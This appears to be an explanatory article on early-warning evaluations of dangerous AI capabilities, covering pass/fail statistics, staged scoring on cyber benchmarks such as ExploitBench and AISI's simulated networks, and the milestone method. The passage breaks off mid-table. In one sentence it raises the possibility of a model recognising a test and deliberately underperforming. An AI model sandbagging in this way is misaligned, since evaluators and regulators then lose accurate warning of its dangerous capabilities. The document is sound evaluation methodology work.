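# Early-warning evaluations: measuring how close an AI system is to a dangerous capability before it ever succeeds

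## Why a success rate of zero says little

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI system has skills that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone acquire a weapon. AI developers run them on their own models, and outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also run them. The results affect whether a developer keeps training a model, whom it lets use the model and how heavily it guards the files that contain it. Early-warning evaluations are those that aim to show how close a system is to a dangerous capability before it has that capability.

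Many of these tests give an agent a long task in a closed-off environment. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and act over many turns. The agent works until it finishes, gives up or uses up its token budget, which is the amount of text the model may read and write. Each attempt is called a run, or sometimes a trajectory. Evaluators repeat the task because language models pick their words partly at random, so the same agent can succeed in one run and make no progress in the next. The end-to-end success rate is the share of runs in which the agent completes the whole task without help. *RangeFactory* (2026), which presents a way to build simulated networks for such tests, scores a run 1 if the agent completed every objective in the chain and 0 if it missed any, then averages the scores to get the rate. A test that records only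 this rate is a pass/fail test.

A pass/fail test cannot separate a model that is nowhere near a dangerous capability from one that is close to it, which still fails the whole task but would succeed after a modest improvement, more attempts or a little help. For example, AISI tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, the first model to complete all 32 steps was Claude Mythos Preview, made by the US developer Anthropic, in 3 of 10 runs. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average but never all 32, so its end-to-end success rate was zero, the same as that of GPT-4o, a 2024 model that AISI ran on the same network.

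### What evaluators want from a warning

Early-warning evaluations are mainly meant to give developers and governments time to prepare safeguards before a dangerous capability arrives. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments, and several governance proposals now rest on "if-then" promises, under which a developer tightens security or pauses training once a system reaches a danger threshold (the level of capability at which the developer or a government has decided to require stronger safeguards). Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, noted in a 2025 call for proposals that such promises depend on accurate evaluations, and that existing evaluations did more to measure current performance than to predict future performance. If a system scores zero on a test until the day it first succeeds, the developer has no time to prepare the safeguards before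 they are needed.

The goal of early warning is older than most of the methods for it. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed that before a large training run, a developer should test weaker models, including its earlier models and small experimental ones, for early warning signs and try to forecast how the planned model would score. They also asked for tests that cover a wide range of difficulty and give numerical results where possible, so that researchers could track a capability as it approached a danger threshold. They acknowledged that some capabilities emerge only at larger scale, in which case tests on small models provide little basis for a forecast.

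METR, a non-profit evaluator formerly called ARC Evals, turned the aim into a procedure in March 2024. Its example protocol covered AI systems that could carry out harmful projects on their own. It used tasks that take a person from about a minute to 256 hours, and combined the success rates into a continuous score, in hours of human work, rather than a single pass or fail. METR wanted developers to be able to set a safety margin on this scale and track how much of it was left. If the score was below one hour, METR thought it unlikely that even a fourfold scale-up of the model would bring a substantial risk of catastrophe.

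METR described the protocol as only "a conservative early warning". It meant that the thresholds should be low, and that a developer who crossed one should often pause and build better tests before paying for expensive protections against a risk that might not exist. METR itself pointed out that this lets a developer under commercial pressure write the new test after failing the old one. Google DeepMind later adopted the phrase. Its safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes at length, bases its testing around "early warning evaluations", with an alert threshold that the company can move if progress starts to become too fast for its safety buffer.

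### What ten failures rule out

Suppose an agent fails all ten of its runs. If its true success rate is r, the probability of ten failures is (1 − r)^10, which is about 5% at r = 26% and smaller at higher rates. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten failures therefore rule out success rates above about 26%, but not lower ones. An agent that takes over the network one time in five would still fail all ten runs in about 11% of such tests.

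For n failures in n runs, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With five runs per task, a common number, the limit is 45%. With 100 runs it is 3.0%. An evaluator can also calculate how many straight failures would bring the limit below some small rate ε. The number is log(0.05)/log(1 − ε), rounded up, as in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026). For ε = 1%, it is 299. Kaur (2026) gets the same number for tests that count harmful outputs in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, because the arithmetic does not depend on what the rare event is.

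Medicine has for decades used a shortcut called the "rule of three". If a complication does not occur in n operations, the upper 95% limit on its risk is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, surgeons at the University of Cologne, were worried about colleagues who reported zero deaths or complications in a series of operations, and reminded them of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. They recommend it for n above 30. At n = 10 it gives 30%, slightly above the exact 26%.

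All 299 runs would take a lot of compute. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for one run on The Last Ones, so 299 full-length runs would use about 30 billion tokens for one model on one task.

Even a 1% success rate may be too high to ignore, because someone who can start an agent once can usually start it a hundred times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. But the attempts may not be independent. If the rate is 1% because the agent can beat one target in a hundred and has no chance against the rest, a hundred attempts on the same well-defended target gain the attacker nothing. Real defenders may also notice the first few failures and lock the attacker out, whereas AISI's simulated networks carry no penalty for setting off alarms.

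How much a low success rate matters also depends on the task. METR considered whether an agent that completes a task 10% of the time is already a risk. It thought there was little or no risk for most of the tasks in its 2024 protocol, because these were routine jobs, and an agent would have to complete dozens of them in sequence to gather resources and become hard to shut down. An agent that fails at each job nine times in ten will not get far. METR contrasted this with building a biological weapon, where people fear a single success among many parallel attempts.

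### The same zero from very different agents

A simple model of a long task shows how much information a pass/fail test discards. Suppose a task has 32 defined stages, and an evaluator can check whether the agent completes each one. Assume that the agent passes every stage with the same probability p, whatever happened earlier, and that the first failure ends the run. The agent's success rate on the whole task is then p^32.

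The average number of stages passed takes one more step. The agent gets through stage k only if it has passed all of the first k stages, which has probability p^k. Adding these up from k = 1 to k = 32 gives

p + p² + … + p^32 = p(1 − p^32)/(1 − p)

| Reliability per stage (p) | End-to-end success rate | Average stages passed, of 32 | Chance that ten runs all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.08% | 4.0 | 99% |
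| 0.90 | 3.4% | 8.7 | 71% |
| 0.98 | 52% | 23.3 | 0.06% |

The first two agents will usually produce the same pass/fail result, zero out of ten. Yet the agent at 0.90 succeeds about 43 times as often as the one at 0.80, and at 0.98 it would succeed more than half the time. Kaur measures the strength of a test result by comparing how probable it is under two rival hypotheses. Ten straight failures have a probability of 99% for the weaker agent and 71% for the stronger, so ten long runs provide very little evidence, shifting the odds between the two by a factor of only 1.4.

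The average number of stages separates the two agents better, at 4.0 for the weaker and 8.7 for the stronger, but it is still noisy with only ten runs. Under the same assumptions, the count in a single run has a standard deviation of about 4.5 stages for the weaker agent and 8.4 for the stronger, so two ten-run averages will occasionally come out in the wrong order.

Luck also affects when a pass/fail test first records a success. The agent at 0.90, for example, has a 29% chance of completing the task at least once in ten runs. For this reason, METR advised against thresholds of the form "does the model do this at least once", adding that they tempt people to rerun the test until they get the answer they want. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI researchers, guards against flukes by counting a task as "unlocked"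 only when a model has solved it in at least two separate runs.

Assuming equal reliability at every stage is a big simplification. Real stages differ in difficulty. Real agents can retry after a mistake or find a way around it, and missing a clue early on can hurt them much later. The most important departure from the assumption is a single stage that the agent cannot pass at all. An agent with p = 0.98 on the first 31 stages and no chance on the last one passes 22.8 stages on average, slightly fewer than the 23.3 in the table, but its end-to-end success rate is 0% instead of 52%. A high average therefore doesn't prove that an agent is close to having the capability.

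### Three readings of a zero

An agent can score zero because it cannot do the task, because it can do it but rarely does, or because the test failed to draw the ability out.

The statistics above deal with rare success, which evaluators can address with more runs, or with tighter bounds from failures at single stages where they can test those separately. More runs don't help if the test fails to draw the ability out. If the scaffold is clumsy or the token budget too small, 299 failures show that the success rate is below 1% for that scaffold and budget, and someone with a better set-up may see a different rate. Kaur insists that the measured rate is a property of the model, the procedure, the scoring rule and the sampling together, so an evaluator can change it without changing the model.

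Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, and there is plenty of evidence that it matters. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that, without any change to the model, it did much better at some problems when prompted to reason step by step. A more worrying possibility is that a model recognises the test and underperforms on purpose, in which case more of the usual elicitation might not help.

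The most systematic evidence on token budgets comes from McFadyen and colleagues, who ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far more tokens than usual and let the models submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models examined were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. But nearly doubling the budget on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro added only 0.3 points, and scores on a medical benchmark hardly changed.

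Plotting steps completed against tokens spent can help to distinguish an agent that cannot do the task from one that has run out of budget. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still completing more steps as they approached 100 million tokens. For those models, a zero would reflect the budget as much as the model's ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had levelled off, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had probably hit a floor in its capability. This is reasonable evidence of inability, though they note that it applies only to the simple scaffold they used.

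METR recommended a more laborious check, which is to read the record of every run that did not get full marks and work out why the agent failed, in case the fault lay in the task, the scoring or the software. It also said that if a developer's own team cannot improve a model's performance much in a month of trying, that is "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will without a large effort. But the team may have missed an easy trick, and what takes a large effort now may be easy in a year.

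Even when an agent really cannot do a task, it may not be obvious which ability it lacks. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, built a task to test whether an agent can find a piece of information, carry out other actions and then use the information again. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash looked bad at reusing the information, but the intermediate stages showed that many runs had failed before the model ever saw it. In one set of 92 runs, with a neutral message inserted as a control, the model never found the information in about a third of them, and it generally finished the task when it did. A pass/fail score would have led people to blame memory when the weakness was in searching.

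AISI had the same problem with its second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control systems. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it. The model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. In May AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs.

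## Dividing a task into stages and scoring progress

AISI follows an attack step by step instead of recording only the outcome, so it could see that Claude Mythos Preview had got stuck in the office part of Cooling Tower. Evaluators who track progress this way have to decide what counts as a stage, what would prove that an agent has completed it, and how much it adds to the score. These decisions affect how close a failing model appears to be to a dangerous capability.

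### From a threat to a list of checks

An evaluator starts with a threat scenario, which sets out who might do harm, what they know at the start and what they want to achieve. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) chose an attacker who knows about a flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. V8's developers have already fixed the flaw, but some computers will still have the old version, and the attacker wants to run their own code on them. For each of 41 real V8 bugs, the agent gets a short description and the text of the fix, but no example attack. These bugs are hard to exploit, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working attack on each.

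The evaluator then lists what the attacker must achieve along the way. Lee and Brumley followed the order in which a human specialist would approach the problem. They listed 16 capabilities, which they call flags, in five tiers, from tier 5 (lowest) to tier 1 (highest).

| Tier | Flags | What the agent has achieved | How a program checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Reached the part of V8 that the fix changed | A tool records which lines of code ran |
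| 4 | 3 | Triggered the bug | The old version crashes or reports a memory error; comparison with the fixed version confirms the cause |
| 3 | 4 | Gained limited control of memory inside V8's sandbox | The agent's code must find or change random values there |
| 2 | 5 | Gained access to memory outside the sandbox | The same kind of challenge, outside the sandbox |
| 1 | 2 | Took control of the program and ran its own code | A random value turns up where only such code could have put it |

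The sandbox walls off the memory that web pages use, so that a bug there does not expose the rest of the program.

A good check requires something the agent could not produce without completing the stage. Shao and colleagues credit a stage only when the record of the run contains evidence of it, such as a reply from a service, and give no credit for trying the right action. ExploitBench draws new random values for every check and runs each submission three times, with the memory arranged differently each time. The agent earns the flag only if all three runs succeed.

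This makes the score more trustworthy, but Lee and Brumley acknowledge that it gives too little credit to unreliable attacks. Suppose an attack has an independent 70% chance of working in each round. Its chance of passing all three rounds is 0.7³, or 34%. However, the agent can submit as often as it likes and keeps any flag it earns, so its chance of having the flag after five submissions is 88%. If an agent submits only once, the evaluation may miss a partial ability that an early warning should detect.

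The evaluator also has to show that someone can complete the task, because otherwise a score of zero may only mean that the test is broken. Shao and colleagues verified a working solution to every task before they ran any model. CVE-Bench, a set of attacks on web applications, includes a reference solution for each bug. According to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, reproducing and packaging one CVE-Bench bug takes a person 5 to 24 hours.

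### Counts, ladders, rubrics and continuous scores

The simplest graded score is the number of stages completed, which AISI reports for its simulated networks. Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises from four competitions, breaks exercises into subtasks, according to Princeton HAL, which runs a Cybench leaderboard. A stage count treats stages as interchangeable, so an agent that completes stages 1, 2 and 5 gets the same score as one that completes 1, 2 and 3.

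A ladder ranks the stages by how much an attacker could do with each, and the score is the highest stage reached. This makes the score easy to interpret. For example, a model whose best result on ExploitBench is tier 3 can corrupt memory inside the sandbox but has not escaped it. But agents don't always reach the stages in order. In one run that Lee and Brumley describe, Mythos Preview gained limited control of memory before it produced the crash that belongs to the tier below.

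A weighted rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached, suits work with no fixed order, such as a report or a set of errands on the web. Shao and colleagues mention Odysseys, a benchmark that uses rubrics to score partly finished web tasks. OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs, also has a partial score. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, reports partial scores of 72.6% for Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could score 72.6% while finishing far fewer than 72.6% of the tasks, if it got most of the way through the others.

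Some tasks can be scored continuously without being divided into stages. The same announcement includes a test of reading sheet music for string quartets. The score depends on how many corrections the model's version would need, with 1 for a perfect copy. Astra scored 0.84 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19. If only perfect copies had counted as passes, both models would probably have had pass rates near zero.

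A continuous score doesn't always give credit for partial progress. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes SCONE-bench, a simulation in which a model tries to steal money from smart contracts, programs that hold funds on a blockchain. The score is the total stolen, in dollars. On 12 contracts, Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. But a model that finds the flaw in a contract and fails to exploit it scores zero for that contract, as it would on a pass/fail test. The total also depends heavily on the contracts that hold the most money. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the total for Anthropic's models since Claude Opus 4.5 has doubled every 0.7 months, but with only 12 contracts, one or two that hold a lot of money could account for much of that growth.

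Evaluators can also use a set of tasks that range in difficulty and score each one pass/fail. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, used a suite of 226 challenges grouped by predicted difficulty in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. This approach avoids arguments about partial credit, but it requires some tasks that current models can solve, and those may call for different skills from the hardest ones.

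### Where models stopped on ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley ran nine models three times on each bug, all with the same simple scaffold. Each run could last up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. They capped turns instead of money or time because prices and speeds vary a lot between providers. The average run cost $0.77 for MiniMax M2.7 and $203.93 for Mythos Preview.

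The table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which at least one of the three runs reached each level.

| Model | Reached the code (tier 5) | Triggered the bug (tier 4) | Control inside sandbox (tier 3) | Access outside it (tier 2) | Ran its own code (top of tier 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
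| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pass/fail test would have given eight of the nine models a zero, but the ladder splits those eight into two groups. Four could trigger bugs but rarely or never turned one into control of memory. The other four did so on 10 to 16 bugs, but only GPT-5.5 among them got out of the sandbox, on two bugs. On one of those two, it took control of the program but did not run its own code. With Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, it also ran its own code, at about a fifth of the usual cost per run.

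Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox on 21 bugs and went on to run its own code on 18 of them. If later models behave the same way, tier 2 will give little lead time, and a developer that wants a warning would have to act when a model reaches tier 3. However, results from one model are weak evidence of how later models will behave.

Accounts differ on who ran the tests. Cheng and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, say that the company ran all the Claude models itself and gave Lee and Brumley the results and transcripts to verify. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic provided free credits but was not involved in the measurements. Whoever ran the tests, the automatic checks leave less room for favouritism than human graders would.

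Lee and Brumley think the public models were limited by ability rather than by the number of turns, partly because many runs stalled with plenty of turns left. They add that each stage takes about ten times as many turns as the last, but their averages do not support this. Mythos Preview averaged 63 turns to reach tier 5, 139 to reach tier 3 and 206 to reach tier 2, counting only the runs that reached each tier.

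Unused turns also don't show that a model has reached its limit. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) ran two newer open models on ExploitBench with a cap of 2,000 turns. Over 90% of the runs ended because the model declared itself finished or gave up. They then tried a scaffold that prompted the models to keep going. If a model kept trying to stop, the scaffold had it summarise its work and restart from the summary, with any claim that something was impossible marked as unproven. On 21 bugs that Mythos Preview had beaten, this raised the score of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro from 32.4% to 67.0%. MiMo also ran its own code on five of the 21, which it had never done before.

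Even that 67.0% depends on counting a flag if any of the three runs on a bug earned it. The average single run earned 7.62 of the 16 flags, or 48%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts ExploitBench results as an average over runs, while Lee and Brumley's table uses the best of three. The average shows what to expect from one attempt, and the best of three is closer to what a persistent attacker would get.

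ExploitBench stopped separating the strongest models within months. In September, OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. The perfect score implies that all 41 tasks are solvable, but the bugs and their fixes were public, and models may have learned about them in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites this concern as the reason for building a second version from 20 more recently disclosed bugs. Astra scored 39.0% on that version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Memory of the old bugs could explain part of the drop, but the newer bugs may also be harder. OpenAI also describes the newer results as rates of running code, which is a stricter measure than the share of flags earned.

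### Weighting unequal stages

A score that counts flags gives the same credit for reaching the faulty code as for getting control of the program. Reaching the code takes little effort on ExploitBench, because the agent has the text of the fix, which shows where the fault is. Some fixes include a test that triggers the bug. Every model in the table reached the code on at least 38 of the 41 bugs, so two of the 16 flags, or 12.5% of the score, are almost no help in telling which model is more dangerous.

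Because all flags have equal weight, a tier also counts for more when the designer splits it into more flags. Tier 2 has five flags and makes up 31% of the score, while tier 1 has two and makes up 12.5%. If Lee and Brumley had split tier 1 into five flags, taking control of the program would have added more to a model's score. They partly correct for this by giving all 16 flags to any run that ends with the agent running its own code, even if the program never checked some of those flags, as Kang and colleagues explain. An agent with 11 flags can therefore jump to full marks in one step.

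The choice of weights can determine which of two models looks more capable. In an invented example, two models each make ten runs at an attack with four stages. Neither completes the last stage, so both have an end-to-end success rate of zero. The third column shows the share of earlier models' runs that passed each stage, counting only the runs that reached it.

| Stage | Expert time | Earlier models' pass rate | Model A, runs passed | Model B, runs passed |
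|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the right machine | 1 hour | 90% | 10 | 6 |
| Log in to it | 2 hours | 30% | 9 | 6 |
| Search its files for a second password | 6 hours | 70% | 1 | 6 |
| Enter the protected system | 3 hours | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The score is the weighted average of the shares of runs that passed each stage. With equal weights, A leads by 50% to 45%. When stages are weighted by expert time, B leads by 45% to 28%, because the third stage, searching files, takes half of an expert's total time and B passes it far more often. Weighting by observed difficulty, here the share of earlier runs that failed a stage, puts A ahead again, by 38% to 33%. Searching files is slow for a person but fairly easy for a model, so the third stage loses most of its weight.

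The difference between the two scores is

[w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + w₃(a₃ − b₃) + w₄(a₄ − b₄)] / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)

where w is the weight of a stage, and a and b are the shares of runs in which A and B passed it. If A does at least as well as B at every stage, no set of positive weights can put B in front. The ranking can flip only when each model leads somewhere, so it makes sense to compare the models stage by stage before calculating any total.

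In this example, B is probably closer to the whole capability, because it reaches the last stage in six runs out of ten and A reaches it in only one. If a better version of each model always passed that stage and was otherwise unchanged, B would complete the attack 60% of the time and A 10%. Scoring by expert time also ranks B higher, but only by luck, because A would have led by 41% to 34% if the file search had taken an expert one hour instead of six.

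Expert time is a unit that people understand, and it does not change when a new model comes out. But someone has to time experts on every stage, and those times may have little to do with what models find hard.

Observed difficulty avoids that problem, but it depends on which models the evaluator tested. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists results for individual test questions, including a cryptography exercise with a solve rate of 10%. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.667 on it, while the later and generally stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.5. Difficulty measured on one of these models would not fully apply to the other. Weights based on observed difficulty also change as models improve, so last year's score may not be comparable with this year's. And if no model has ever passed a stage, its pass rate is zero, so evaluators can't use it to tell whether the next model will pass or no model will for years.

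An evaluator can avoid some of this by fixing each stage's weight before testing and by publishing the stage results alongside the total score. The stage results are usually more useful than the total as an early warning because they show which obstacle is left.

### Faults that distort a graded score

If a check accepts signs of an attempt, agents will get credit for things they have not done. In early prototypes of ExploitBench, an agent could fake a crash by making the program exit with the same code as a real crash. Lee and Brumley blocked this. In the final version, they found 429 submissions that used a fixed memory address. None earned credit, because the address changed between rounds. A test that checked only once, or relied on the agent's own report, might have accepted some of them.

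Checks can also miss real progress. One family of V8 bugs makes the engine produce wrong code without crashing, but the tier 4 checks mostly detect crashes and memory errors, so an agent may understand such a bug well and still earn nothing in that tier. Technical failures can also hide progress. When Lee and Brumley added reminders to keep working, the number of bugs on which Gemini 3.1 Pro reached tier 3 fell from 16 to 8, but failures in the connection to the model also roughly tripled and cut runs short. Shao and colleagues log such failures separately so that they don't count as a lack of ability.

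Agents often find a route that skips a stage. In each of ExploitGym's 898 pass/fail tasks, the agent's job is to attack a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret as proof. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157. The lower number is the right one for judging whether a model can exploit a given flaw, but a developer worried about harm should also count the other 69 tasks, because the model still broke in. In a staged test, an agent that takes a shortcut may lose points for the stages it skipped and score below a weaker agent that followed the expected path.

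A hard stage early in a task can keep an evaluation from measuring the later ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, failed before it saw the information it was supposed to reuse. Shao and colleagues therefore mark the point where a run first requires the skill they want to test, and report how many runs reach it and how many of those succeed. The second number can mislead if only a few runs reach that point, since those may have been the easier ones. On ExploitBench, seven of the nine models never got past the sandbox, so their results contain almost no information about how they would do on tier 1. An evaluator could find out by starting them from a prepared state beyond the sandbox.

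A program cannot check the outcome of some stages, such as whether a plan for an experiment would work. Evaluators often use another model to judge these. Lee and Brumley avoided model judges because the grade depends on which model is used, and the same submission can get different grades on different days.

Grading is even less reliable when the judge could not do the task itself. It may accept a confident wrong answer or reject a correct one that it does not recognise. If newer models write more persuasively, their scores could rise without any gain in ability, producing a false warning. Evaluators often end up with such a judge because they choose one and then keep using it to test newer models. For example, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade models as recent as Claude Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to medical questions.

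A weaker judge can still grade well if its question is easy enough. In ExploitGym, a program first confirms that the agent has retrieved the secret, so the judge only has to decide which flaw the agent used. A reference solution also helps, because comparing two answers is easier than producing one, but the judge may then mark down an agent that found a different solution. Where neither is possible, human experts can grade a sample of the same runs. They should concentrate on the hardest stages, where the judge is most likely to be wrong and where a mistake would most affect the estimate of how close the model is to the dangerous capability.

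## Estimating full success from stage success rates

Stage results show where a failing agent stops, and they can also be used to estimate its end-to-end success rate. Evaluators measure how often the agent passes each stage once it gets there, then multiply those rates together. They can do this even if no run has completed the task. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this approach in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They called the stages milestones, and other researchers now call the approach the milestone method.

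### How the milestone method works

The evaluator divides the task into stages that the agent has to complete in a fixed order. For each stage they build a prepared state, which looks as if the agent had just finished the stage before. They then run the agent from there several times and record how often it passes. Phuong and colleagues used ten runs per stage, according to Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. The estimate of the end-to-end success rate is

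P = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ

where each q is the chance of passing a stage, given that the agent has passed all the earlier ones.

This multiplication is valid even if the stages are not independent. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a test of navigation between buildings, uses the same formula to count progress within ordinary runs. If 100 runs start, 40 pass stage 1 and 10 of those pass stage 2, then 40/100 × 10/40 is 10/100, the same as the end-to-end rate. If no run passes stage 1, the rate for stage 2 is undefined and the product is zero. The milestone method gets more information by starting extra runs at the later stages, but this requires assuming that an agent starting from a prepared state does as well as one that got there by itself.

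Ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty about each q, so Phuong and colleagues also reported an upper limit for P. They first treated every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updated on the results and took the value that P had a 97.5% chance of falling below. This gives a limit even if the agent fails every run at every stage. If the agent could not pass a stage, they let a human expert help it and converted the amount of help into a probability.

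### An older method for rare events

Statisticians have used the same idea since the 1950s under the name multilevel splitting. Suppose engineers have a computer model of a river and want to know the probability of a ten-metre flood, which is so rare that a million simulated years might not contain one. They take the simulations in which the river reaches six metres, copy the state of the river at that moment, and run many continuations to see how many reach eight metres. Then they do the same from eight metres to ten. Each step is likely enough to measure with a reasonable number of runs, and multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the probability of the flood.

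*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compares the milestone method with subset simulation, a method closely related to splitting that engineers use to estimate how often structures fail. In both older methods, later runs start from states that the simulation has reached or could have reached, but Phuong and colleagues started theirs from a solution that a person had written.

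Evaluators also have less freedom in choosing the stages. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) explains that the estimate is most precise when every level is equally hard to reach from the one before, and adaptive versions of splitting choose the levels during the run to achieve this. This is easy when the levels are heights of a river. It is also possible for single outputs of a language model, if a program can score how close each output comes to the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses adaptive splitting this way, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies subset simulation to the severity of a model's responses. An agent in the middle of a long task usually has no such score, so the evaluator has to use the stages that the task provides.

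### Why splitting a task reduces the noise

Suppose a task has two stages and the agent passes each one time in 20. Its end-to-end success rate is 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400, or 0.25%. If an evaluator runs the whole task 100 times, there is a 78% chance that every run fails and the estimate is zero. If one run succeeds, the estimate is 1%, which is four times too high but is the lowest nonzero estimate that 100 runs can give.

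Now suppose the evaluator does 100 runs of stage 1 and 100 runs of stage 2, with each stage 2 run starting from a completed stage 1. The most likely result is about five passes at each stage, which gives an estimate of 5/100 × 5/100, or 0.25%. Four passes at one stage and six at the other would give 0.24%. The chance that the estimate is zero is only 1.2%. The staged test does better because it collects 100 results on stage 2, whereas only about five of the 100 whole runs would have reached that stage.

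The estimate from whole runs has a standard deviation of 0.50 percentage points, which is twice the success rate being estimated. The estimate from stages has a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 9.6 times lower by exact calculation, and was 9.5 times lower in a simulation of ten million such tests.

The comparison assumes that 200 half-length runs use about as much computation as 100 whole ones. This is reasonable if an agent that fails stage 1 keeps going until its budget runs out. But if the evaluator can stop a run as soon as the agent fails a stage, the 100 whole runs include only about 105 stage attempts, compared with 200 in the staged test. The staged test's advantage for equal computation then falls to about five times.

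With N runs per stage, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true rate, is approximately

[(1/q₁ − 1) + (1/q₂ − 1) + … + (1/qₖ − 1)] / N

When the full success rate P is estimated from N whole runs, the relative variance of the estimate is (1/P − 1)/N. In the example, where each of two stages succeeds 1 time in 20, the value before dividing by N is 20 × 20 − 1 = 399 for whole runs but only 19 + 19 = 38 for the staged estimate, because staging adds the difficulties of the stages instead of multiplying them. Højmark and colleagues prove that the staged value is never larger than the whole-run value. The gap widens as success gets rarer, so the method helps most where pass/fail tests are weakest.

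Each additional stage helps less than the one before. The table shows the same task, which has a 0.25% success rate, divided into increasing numbers of equally hard stages, with 100 runs for each.

| Stages | Pass rate per stage | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Variance compared with whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.50 | the same |
| 2 | 5% | 0.16 | 9.6 times lower |
| 4 | 22% | 0.10 | 27 times lower |
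| 8 | 47% | 0.08 | 43 times lower |
| 16 | 69% | 0.07 | 53 times lower |
| No limit | close to 100% | 0.06 | 65 times lower |

Once the agent passes each stage about half the time, 100 runs measure that rate well, and dividing the task again gains little. As the number of stages grows, the variance approaches P² × ln(1/P)/N, a limit given in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015).

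These gains also depend on the stages being equally hard. If the agent passes stage 1 half the time and stage 2 one time in 200, the end-to-end rate is still 1/400, but staging only halves the variance compared with whole runs. Dangerous tasks may well have stages this uneven. On ExploitBench, for instance, most models reached the sandbox and never got out. In that case, an evaluator should put more of the runs into the hard stage or find a way to divide it.

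### The 2024 test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues compared the estimates with real success rates to check that they were accurate as well as low in variance. They built ten tasks in which each stage depended on the result of the previous one, which should have favoured the method. The tasks had between two and eight stages and involved programming, puzzles and arithmetic. Four came from GAIA, a general test of AI assistants. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 attempted four.

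The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish, asking the agent to submit its answer at each stage. They also ran every stage 100 times separately. For each of these runs, they picked a random run that had passed the previous stage and let the agent continue from its transcript, with whatever remained of its 30-message limit. This meant they did not have to write the earlier stages themselves.

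The whole runs were graded in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent gave the right answer at every stage in the right order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted.

| Task | Model | Stages | Staged estimate (upper limit) | Strict grading | Outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
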